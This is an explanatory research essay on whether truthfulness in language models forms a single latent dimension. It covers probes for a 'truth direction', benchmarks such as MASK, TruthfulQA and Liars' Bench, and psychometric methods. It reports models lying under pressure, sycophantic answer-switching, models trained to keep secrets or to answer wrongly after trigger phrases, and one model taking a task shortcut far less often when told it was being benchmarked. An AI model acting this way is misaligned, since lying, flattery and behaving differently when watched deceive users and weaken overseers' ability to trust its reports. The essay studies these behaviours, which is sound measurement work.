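# Testing whether truthfulness in language models is one latent dimension

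## What it means to say truthfulness is one dimension

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on a large amount of text, then train it further to work as an assistant. These assistants can get facts wrong, agree with users who are mistaken, bluff when they don't know the answer, and lie under pressure, such as when someone asks for misleading copy. Truthfulness is the general term for avoiding all of these failures.

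Researchers often treat these behaviours as measures of a single quantity, either by giving a model one honesty score or by speaking of "the truth direction" inside it. They assume that a model that resists lying under pressure will also tend to correct a mistaken user, for the same underlying reason. Someone who holds this assumption can build a lie detector from simple false sentences about geography and expect it to catch a model that is telling a customer what the customer wants to hear. If the assumption is wrong, the detector may miss that case, and the honesty score averages behaviours that are barely related.

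### Accuracy, honesty and sycophancy

Accuracy is how often a model's statements match the facts. Honesty is how far its statements match what the model itself represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a model a neutral question several times and take a consistent answer as its belief. Then they give the model a reason to state something else, such as a request for a press statement in which a different number would be more convenient. They define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the model's belief and is made to get someone to accept it as true. They write the misleading purpose into the scenarios and do not separately check whether the model intends to mislead.

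Suppose a model correctly answers a neutral question by giving the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4 per cent, then writes in a campaign leaflet that it was under 5 per cent. The model is dishonest even though its knowledge is accurate. A model that represents the Great Wall of China as a mainly symbolic project, and describes it that way whenever asked, is honest but inaccurate.

Sycophancy is changing or shading an answer to agree with the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) produce clear cases of it by asking a model the same science question twice. The second time, they add a short biography of the user (a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, say) and the answer the user favours. If the model drops its own answer for the user's, they count the switch as a sycophantic lie. Switching usually makes the model less accurate as well as less honest,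 but when the user is right and the model's first answer was wrong, it makes the model more accurate and less honest. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a wrong claim from exaggerated praise of the user, which can accompany a correct answer.

### Two meanings of "dimension"

In statistics, a dimension is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from several measures they can observe. Intelligence is the standard example. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) traces the method to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence tests. The method relies on a condition called local independence, which means that the observed measures don't predict one another among subjects with the same value of the latent variable. For example, if an underlying level of honesty is all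 that a set of tests share, then among equally honest models, knowing that one resisted flattery doesn't help predict whether it admits ignorance. A latent variable estimated from correlations among scores is called a factor, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. Tests are unidimensional if a single latent variable accounts for all the dependence among them.

The other meaning is geometrical. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The list has 8,192 entries in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many axes. A direction is a line through this space. A text's position on the line is a single number, found by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. A probe is a simple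 classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property such as "false" from the activations. They often judge it by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running, or remove the direction, and look at how the output changes.

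### Four claims under one name

Because both meanings are in use, "truthfulness is one dimension" can refer to at least four claims. Each claim requires different data to test, and different results would refute it.

(a) *Across models, one factor explains which models are more honest.* The data are a table with models as rows and honesty tests as columns. The claim fails if clusters of tests remain correlated after the factor is removed, or if some tests have loadings on it that are near zero or have the wrong sign. On the widest reading, which counts stating facts correctly as one of the behaviours, there is already some evidence against the claim. Over 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and of −0.60 between honesty and compute. Together, these figures imply that the rank correlation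 between accuracy and honesty in those models is negative, between about −0.13 and −0.91.

(b) *Within one model, a single tendency explains which situations produce lies.* Here the rows of the table are situations with different instructions, users and incentives, and the model is the same throughout. If the claim is true, whatever makes the model more likely to fabricate a statistic also makes it more likely to flatter and to bluff. A situation that reliably increases one kind of lying but reduces another or leaves it unchanged counts against the claim.

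(c) *One direction in the activations separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every domain.* The obvious test is whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood works on another. Failure is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because the probe may have learned a feature specific to its training domain and missed a general one. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on other falsehoods did little better than chance on sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), but a probe trained on all the domains together did well. A jointly trained probe can also succeed when the domains share no feature, because if each domain has its own direction, the sum of those directions may well separate true from false in all of them. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a probe that is trained on as many domains as possible and still drops to chance on a new one.

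(d) *Moving the activations along that direction changes all the honesty behaviours together.* This fails if steering improves factual answers but leaves flattery unchanged or makes it worse. It can fail even where (c) holds, just as a thermometer needle tracks a room's temperature but pushing the needle does not warm the room. Ying and colleagues report a similar result, in which steering along their most general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers.

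### How the claims come apart

The table shows how four models might score in two invented worlds on two tests, one of lying under pressure and one of flattery. Each score is the percentage of honest answers.

| Model | World 1, pressure | World 1, flattery | World 2, pressure | World 2, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | 55 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 40 | 80 |
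| S | 85 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

In World 1, developers differ only in how much effort they put into honesty, and that effort always covers both behaviours. The correlation between the two scores is therefore 1, and one factor explains which models are more honest. Inside each model, the two behaviours may still depend on separate mechanisms. Suppose lies under pressure show up along one direction and flattering lies along another at right angles to it. A probe for pressure lies then scores 0.5 on flattery, so (a) holds and (c) fails. The factor comes from differences in developers' effort. A probe trained on both tests would learn the sum of the two directions and look general, but it would fail on a third kind of lie with its own direction.

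In World 2, every model has one direction that marks false statements as false in any context, and a probe trained on either test works on the other. The direction affects the models' answers differently because their training differed. Developers trained P against both lying under pressure and flattery, Q against only lying under pressure, R against only flattery, and S against neither. The correlation between the two tests is exactly zero. In this world, (c) holds but (a) fails.

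Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor which explains differences between people carries no information about what goes on inside any one of them. Saying that Einstein outscored John on an intelligence test because he was more intelligent compares two people, but it doesn't establish that a quantity called intelligence was at work in Einstein's head. Height is different, they argue, because Einstein in platform shoes could reach the upper shelves of the library, just as a taller person could. The dimension along which people differ in height is therefore also one along which a single person can move. The closest equivalent for language models is steering, and claim (d) in effect assumes that honesty is like height, so that the dimension along which models differ is also one along which a single model can be moved.

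The gap is wide in data on people. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults work on nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days. Between people, the tasks showed the familiar general factor. Within a person, from day to day, that factor was much less prominent, and the pattern differed from one person to the next. One reason to expect this, according to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, is that tasks can share a resource such as attention. People with more attention to spare do better on two tasks at once, but on any given day the attention that goes to one task is unavailable for the other. Language models could similarly show (a) without (b). An assistant told to be brief and decisive might flatter less and bluff more, even if the models that flatter least also tend to bluff least.

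### Why anyone expected a single dimension

Much of the discussion of a truth direction goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They used LLaMA-2 models of three sizes and simple template sentences stating that a city is in a country, that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning, or that one number is larger than another. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence, usually over the full stop. Their simplest probe uses the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation over true sentences and μ⁻ the average over false ones.

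Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish–English sentences with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger models, even though numbers and Spanish vocabulary share little except that statements about them can be true. The probes could not simply have been detecting how probable a sentence was. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, so a probable negated sentence can be false, and probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text tended to do worse than chance on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along θ while a model labelled Spanish–English sentences as true or false. When the direction came from sentences about cities and their negations, the shift moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output on false sentences 85 per cent of the way to its usual output on true ones, and its output on true sentences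 97 per cent of the way to its usual output on false ones.

The same paper also contained counter-evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" sentences was opposite to the one for "smaller than" sentences, and the two lined up only in the 70-billion-parameter model. The directions for sentences about cities and for their negations were almost at right angles in some layers. In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark gave three possible explanations. The model might have no truth feature, only features that sometimes go with truth. It might have separate truth features for different types of statement. Or it might have one truth feature mixed with others that go with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others. They leaned towards the third, partly because probes generalised better after training on statements together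 with their opposites. It is still unclear whether there is one truth direction or several. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that the directions depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

Marks and Tegmark used "truth" to mean the truth value of a simple, uncontroversial sentence, and they explicitly set aside deception, false answers given on instruction, and question answering. Later discussions of "the truth direction" are often less careful about scope. Marks and Tegmark's result supports a narrow form of (c), but it does not show whether a model's own lies fall along the same line.

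If a model has one direction for truth about both numbers and vocabulary, we also need to explain how it learned that direction, since nobody labels most of the training text as true or false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that the model learns it from similarities among reliable sources. Internet text comes from many writers and outlets, which they call agents. No agent is right about everything, but those that are usually right tend to share features such as a formal style and agree on certain facts. The BBC and the New York Times fall into one cluster, and conspiracy sites fall into another. A model can predict all this text better if it infers which cluster a passage belongs to. The reliable cluster is the "truthful persona", and a representation of it would let the model use the same feature to distinguish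 true from false across subjects.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe could predict from the model's activations on the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 per cent. Further training on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent, and training on false answers cut it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it. These results are what we would expect if one shared feature controlled truthfulness across topics, but a simpler explanation remains possible. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, so a model can improve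 a good deal by learning to answer "no". On a second collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54 to 59 per cent, well inside the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent.

Their synthetic experiment bears more directly on the number of dimensions. They trained small models from scratch on equations by invented agents, where each operator had a true reading and a false one (such as addition and subtraction). In one set-up, some agents were reliable on every operator, while in the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about the rest. Only models trained in the first set-up treated a truthful agent as truthful on an operator they had never seen that agent use. On this account, the training data determines whether truthfulness is one dimension. A model can use a single persona if the people who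 are right about medicine are also right about history, but it will need several if reliability varies by subject. Joshi and colleagues saw a hint of the second pattern in Alpaca, where the probe did much better on economics than on stereotypes, and they acknowledge that there may be smaller clusters of truthful agents.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a truth direction can arise even without telltale style. They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Their training examples are strings of four symbols, x y x′ y′, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the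 first pair which kind of string it is reading can predict the last symbol better. When the number of possible attributes is large, the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per string. That is a full bit if half the strings are true, and still about 0.08 of a bit if 99 per cent are.

After training, the contributions of subject and attribute partly cancel only when the attribute is the one the model has memorised for that subject, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector. The next step in the network rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in position that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the last symbol after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their simplest model no linear separation exists without the rescaling. With 99 per cent of strings true,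 a trainable version memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and the truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

There is suggestive evidence that real text and real models behave this way. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones, and steering the model towards the "true" side tended to raise that probability again. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The news finding is weaker than it sounds, because the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled visit, which an article can report accurately.

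Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several. They trained on one relation at a time, such as which language a person speaks, and left open whether the encoding would carry over to another relation. Their model gives a reason to expect a truth direction for each relation. For relations to share a direction, truths about languages and truths about capitals would also have to appear together in the training text. A direction for honesty would require more than that, because no string in their data involves a user who would prefer a different answer.

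## Choosing honesty measures and the models to test

To test claim (a) or (b), researchers need a table with honesty tests as columns and test-takers (models or situations) as rows. They have to choose both before doing any statistics, and a poor choice can predetermine the result.

### Which behaviours to measure

A fair set of tests should measure at least five behaviours: whether a model lies when it has a reason to, whether it drops its answer when a user disagrees, whether it admits that it doesn't know something, whether it repeats common misconceptions, and whether it conceals information by leaving it out.

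Existing benchmarks cover these unevenly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes fabrication (stating something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) and pragmatic distortion (misleading people with true statements, through framing or emphasis). All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Omission is hard to score because researchers must first specify what the model should have said. One remedy the paper suggests is to pair a benchmark of factual claims with a version that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts.

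A narrow set of tests can produce a single dimension by construction. Suppose that lying under pressure and concealment are unrelated across models, and that any two tests of the same behaviour correlate at 0.6. If k of the p tests in the table measure one behaviour and correlate at r, the best weighted sum of those k scores captures this share of the table's total variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / p

The models are the same in each of these three cases. With three pressure tests and three concealment tests, one sum captures 37 per cent of the variance and a second captures another 37 per cent, so both dimensions are easy to see. With five pressure tests and one concealment test, the shares are 57 and 17 per cent, and the concealment test looks like a bad test that researchers should drop. With five pressure tests alone, one sum captures 68 per cent and no other sum captures more than 8 per cent.

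### MASK and TruthfulQA

MASK, the benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, has 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of them private to check for overfitting. Each example centres on a proposition with one variable part, which is either a number or a yes-or-no value.

To establish the model's belief, the researchers ask it the neutral question three times. For a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. If the model's answers are inconsistent, they treat it as having no belief. People wrote the pressure prompts, which may ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood or to defend something false it said earlier. A second language model reads each answer given under pressure and records the value the answer commits to, and a program compares that value with the belief. If the tested model evades the question or has no belief, the example counts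 as neither honest nor a lie. In one group of scenarios, the developer's instructions supply the relevant facts, so the researchers don't need to ask about beliefs.

The labels are reasonably good. The automatic verdict agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4 per cent of the time on 150 examples. When they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies agreed with the verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases.

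Lie rates in the original tests ranged from 13 per cent for the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Honesty fell as training compute rose, but this is partly an artefact. Small models often have no consistent belief, and without one their answers can't count as lies. When Ren and colleagues left out those examples, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten answers was one. Their data are stronger evidence that scale alone doesn't improve honesty than that it reduces it.

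Recent models score much higher. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* gives the percentage of examples without a lie, and its top entries score about 96. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3, compared with 49.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports 95.4 for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to.

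Honesty scores from different sources aren't always comparable. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a rate of 0.67 per cent for a later model, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. It is safer to run every model through the same code, such as the open implementation in Inspect Evals' *MASK*.

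TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) scores answers against the facts without separately testing what the model believes, so a model that repeats a misconception gets the same score whether or not it believes it. The questions put no pressure on the model to lie, so its answers are roughly what Ren and colleagues would record as beliefs, and the score is closer to MASK's accuracy score than to its honesty score. At first, larger models scored worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, but even larger ones later scored better. TruthfulQA still belongs in the table if "truthfulness" includes stating facts correctly, but researchers should treat it as a measure of accuracy and include a plain knowledge test beside it.

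Treating MASK's six scenario types as separate honesty tests would be a mistake. Most of them use the same rule about beliefs, so a model with few stable beliefs will avoid lies on all of those. Counting them separately would produce a method factor, which is shared variation caused by how the researchers measured honesty.

### Lie types in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers a wider range of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) explains that the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Six of the benchmark's seven settings appear below, and the details of the last two shown come from *Telling FIBS* (2026).

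| Setting | What prompts the lie | What the model misstates |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | An instruction to convince the user | A fact about itself, such as whether it is an AI |
| Gender secret | Training to keep a secret | Whether it knows the user's gender |
| Harm-pressure choice | A harmful context, such as bioweapons work | The answer to a multiple-choice question |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | A question about a hazardous task | Whether it knows the answer |
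| Soft trigger | Training to answer wrongly after certain opening phrases | The answer to a true-or-false question |
| Instructed deception | An instruction to deceive | Whether a simple statement is correct |

Liars' Bench contains replies from only four open models and is mainly used to test lie detectors, which often work in one setting and fail in another. Four models are too few to fill the rows needed for claim (a), but researchers could run some of the benchmark's settings on many more. The best candidates are the convincing game and the harm-pressure settings. In the gender-secret and soft-trigger settings, the models lie because researchers trained them to, so their lie rates are weak evidence of how honest the original models were.

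It is also unclear whether some of these trained models are lying at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. They tested whether gender-secret models used the hidden information in new tasks, such as translating into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models from Liars' Bench used this information much less reliably than models they had trained themselves. Role-play creates a similar problem with ordinary models, because a model playing a character may adopt the character's beliefs.

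### Making a high score mean honest

Researchers need to orient every column so that a higher score means more honesty. They can subtract a lie rate from 100, but they must still decide how to treat evasions and missing beliefs. The table below uses Ren and colleagues' results for four models. The last column leaves out the unclear cases and gives honest answers as a percentage of honest answers and lies combined.

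| Model | Lies (%) | Honest answers (%) | 100 minus lies | Honest share of clear cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 73.4 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 55.5 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 37.0 | 18 |

Llama 3.2 1B is the most honest of the four models if honesty means avoiding lies, but it ranks below Claude 3.7 Sonnet when unclear cases are excluded. The last column is the better measure for most purposes, though it ignores evasion, which can be a form of concealment. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that MASK classifies lies of omission as evasion. Only a separate concealment test can distinguish a model that politely declines to answer from one that hides what the user needs to know.

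Tests of admitting ignorance need similar care, because "I don't know" is honest only when it is true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in the harm-pressure knowledge report, a denial is a lie if the model answered the question in a neutral setting and honest if there is no evidence that it knew the answer. A test should therefore mix questions the model can answer with questions it can't, so that a model that always says "I don't know" doesn't get a perfect score.

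xAI measures sycophancy as the drop in accuracy when a user supplies misleading context. This misses cases where a model switches from one wrong answer to another that the user prefers. Counting switches to the user's answer catches them. Researchers should also repeat the question without the user's opinion, since some answers change by chance.

Researchers should decide from each test's definition whether a higher score means more or less honesty, before looking at any correlations. If they reverse a test's scores because they correlate negatively with the others, they remove evidence against a single dimension.

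### Choosing the test-takers

Researchers could test claim (a) on separate models and claim (b) on one model under many prompts. They could also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to test a different claim, that honesty behaviours develop together. Two unrelated behaviours that both improve during training will correlate strongly across checkpoints, so it is better to correlate the changes between one checkpoint and the next.

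When a study tests one model under many prompts, the prompts themselves can create the factor. When Ren and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful, its honesty score rose by about 12 points. If the prompts differ mainly in how strongly they ask for honesty, scores on all the tests will rise and fall together because of that difference. The prompts should instead vary the incentives, the users and the topics.

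If some prompts look more like tests than others, a factor across prompts may also partly reflect how easily the model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was quick and tentative, used one task, and measured cheating rather than lying.

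Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they aren't fully independent. Of the 32 models in Ren and colleagues' full results, 21 belong to Meta's Llama family or Alibaba's Qwen family. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B lied in 43.5 and 44.9 per cent of cases, and treating them as independent would be close to counting one model twice. The same problem arises when one model is tested with different settings. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1 with extended thinking and 72.3 without it. That difference is useful evidence about (b), but it doesn't add a second independent model for (a). Similarly, the table of capability scores in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has 21 rows but only 18 models, from seven developers.

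We can estimate the cost of this overlap. Suppose there are n models in families of m, and that two models from the same family correlate at ρ₁ on one test and ρ₂ on another. For judging whether the two tests are related at all, the effective number of models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

With 30 models in families of five and both correlations at 0.8, the effective sample size is about eight. In a sample of 30 independent models, two unrelated tests will correlate beyond ±0.36 only about one time in twenty. With eight, that threshold rises to about ±0.7, so a fairly strong correlation could easily be chance. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one model per family, or by leaving out each family in turn to check whether the result holds.

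### How many models are enough

The number of models needed depends on how small a difference the analysis has to detect. Suppose tests of the same behaviour correlate at 0.5 and tests of different behaviours at 0.3, which would suggest two related dimensions. With 30 independent models, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from 0.17 to 0.73, which includes 0.3. With 100, it runs from 0.34 to 0.63, but the interval around 0.3 still overlaps it. The intervals stop overlapping only at nearly 300 models. Averaging over several pairs of tests lowers that number, and similarity between models from the same family raises it.

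Studies of honesty across models are usually much smaller. Ren and colleagues used 27 models in their comparison with compute, and Cooney and colleagues ran their lie detectors on 31. Samples of this size can reveal a very strong common factor or a clear negative correlation, but they can't reliably distinguish one dimension from two that are moderately correlated. A large sample is easier to get for claim (b), because researchers can write hundreds of prompts. However, slight rewordings of one prompt are no more independent than models from one family.

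### Ceiling effects

Even a large sample of models is of little use if almost all of them get near-perfect scores. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a sycophancy rate of 0.04 per cent, up from 0.01 per cent for Grok 4.5. Scores like these have almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

The best MASK scores are approaching the same limit. If a model avoids lying on 96 per cent of 500 examples, its score has a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only one point, a true correlation of 0.6 with another, perfectly measured test would appear as about 0.45. Two behaviours could therefore look less related than they are because models have become good at one of the tests. Ceilings can also create false dimensions. Easy tests separate only the weaker models and hard tests only the stronger ones, so tests may cluster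 by difficulty even if they all measure the same thing.

Adding older and smaller models restores some variation in scores, but it also brings in more models without stable beliefs. Harder tests avoid that trade-off. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lie rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 per cent. Repeating prompts this way could help separate today's leading models, if they still lie occasionally.

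## Checking that honesty measures agree with each other and differ from other traits

A factor analysis of honesty tests is informative only if the tests measure honesty. Before running one, researchers need to know whether different ways of measuring the same behaviour agree, and whether the tests instead measure something else, such as general capability.

Psychologists call this construct validity, an idea Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A construct is a theoretical quantity, such as anxiety or honesty, that has no agreed standard measure. Researchers can't compare a new honesty test with a perfect one, so they check whether its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes construct validity as accumulated evidence for a particular interpretation of scores. On this view, a questionnaire that measures honesty in people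 may measure something else when a language model fills it in.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below has two traits, not lying under pressure and admitting ignorance. Researchers measure each by behaviour (scoring what models do in test scenarios) and by self-report (asking models how they usually behave). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

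| | Pressure, behaviour | Ignorance, behaviour | Pressure, self-report | Ignorance, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, behaviour | (0.85) | | | |
| Ignorance, behaviour | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Pressure, self-report | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Ignorance, self-report | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same trait agree, but here they correlate at only 0.25. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely, but here they correlate at 0.70 when they share a method, compared with 0.20 when they don't. A researcher who had only the two behavioural tests would see just the 0.70 and might conclude that both behaviours come from a single honesty trait.

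We can split up the variance if we assume each score is a sum of independent parts. Different traits measured by different methods correlate at 0.20, which can come only from something common to all four measures, so that common part is 20 per cent of the variance. Sharing a method raises the correlation to 0.70, so the method contributes 50 per cent. Sharing a trait raises it only to 0.25, so the trait contributes 5 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent is specific to each measure. Most of the apparent unity is therefore a method factor. That factor could arise if one grading program rewarded a cautious tone in every behavioural test, or if some models gave flattering answers to every question about themselves.

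Adding up all four scores would not reveal the problem. The sum captures 54 per cent of the total variance, and a reader could easily mistake it for a general honesty factor. The next component, the contrast between behaviour and self-report, captures 31 per cent.

Campbell and Fiske wanted to show that traits were distinct, so their rules need some adapting here. They required the correlation between two measures of one trait to be clearly above zero, and to exceed the correlations between different traits, whether or not those shared a method. But if two honesty behaviours really are one trait, a behavioural test of one should predict a self-report of the other about as well as it predicts a self-report of the same behaviour. The most useful number for testing unity is therefore the correlation between different behaviours measured by different methods. These are invented values for three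 possible cases:

| What is true | Same behaviour, different methods | Different behaviours, same method | Different behaviours, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honesty trait | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Two separate traits | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mostly a method factor | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Agreement between methods is usually the easiest rule to satisfy. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the rules to language models playing people with assigned personalities. Two measures of the same trait correlated significantly in 99 per cent of 360 checks. That correlation also exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but only in 71 per cent of the checks.

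Method effects also appear in ordinary AI benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked what made two benchmarks rank the models similarly. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they compared the effects of sharing a concept and sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or grading by another language model). Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14. When they grouped formats into just two categories, graded by a language model or not, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

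Honesty was not one of their concepts, but honesty tests also differ in how they are scored. MASK uses a language model to read the answers, while researchers often run TruthfulQA as multiple choice. If two honesty tests agree and use the same kind of grader, researchers should rescore at least one another way before treating the agreement as evidence of a shared trait.

### Self-report and behaviour

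Questionnaires are a particularly risky way to measure honesty, because a dishonest model may well describe itself as honest. Their advantages are that they are easy to run and that models answer questions about themselves consistently.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested how well models' self-reports predict their behaviour in general. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match with behaviour might only have meant that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as agreeing with users, hedging, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

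The questionnaire did extremely well on the usual internal checks. Its factors were almost identical in two halves of the data, and items on the same factor agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was at least 0.93). Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500.

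Human and language-model raters agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because a perfect questionnaire could still have reached between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, or readiness to refuse and be cautious. Human and language-model ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63, but self-reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Self-reports matched human ratings best on verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance.

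The study shows that a questionnaire can produce stable, replicable factors that are poor guides to behaviour. None of the five factors is honesty, so the study doesn't show that self-reported honesty is worthless. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios with four options, which produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −0.07).

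Using language models as raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that two automated measures can agree for reasons that human raters don't share. In a matrix with only self-reports and language-model ratings, that agreement could look like convergent validity.

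Questions about a particular answer may work better than questions about general habits. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 test items. After almost every answer, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. Sixteen models were more likely to keep an answer if it was correct, though the correlation was only 0.18 on average. Three showed essentially no relationship, and DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw correct answers and keep wrong ones (−0.80).

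These reports also suggest that admitting ignorance may not be a single behaviour. Models that kept more of their wrong answers also bet on more of them (a correlation of 0.82). These two measures should agree, but the questions came one after the other and concerned the same mistakes, so some of the agreement may be a method effect. Keeping wrong answers was almost unrelated to withdrawing answers that most models kept (−0.10). If that holds in larger samples, a model's reluctance to admit mistakes is a poor predictor of whether it also disowns good answers. With only 20 models, the 95 per cent interval for this second correlation runs from about −0.52 to 0.36, which allows for a moderate relationship in either direction.

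### Human honesty questionnaires

Researchers tried human questionnaires on language models first. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the multitrait-multimethod matrix to two personality questionnaires. A trait passed the discriminant test if the correlation between its scores on the two questionnaires exceeded their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. Both questionnaires were self-report, so the test could not show whether the scores predicted behaviour.

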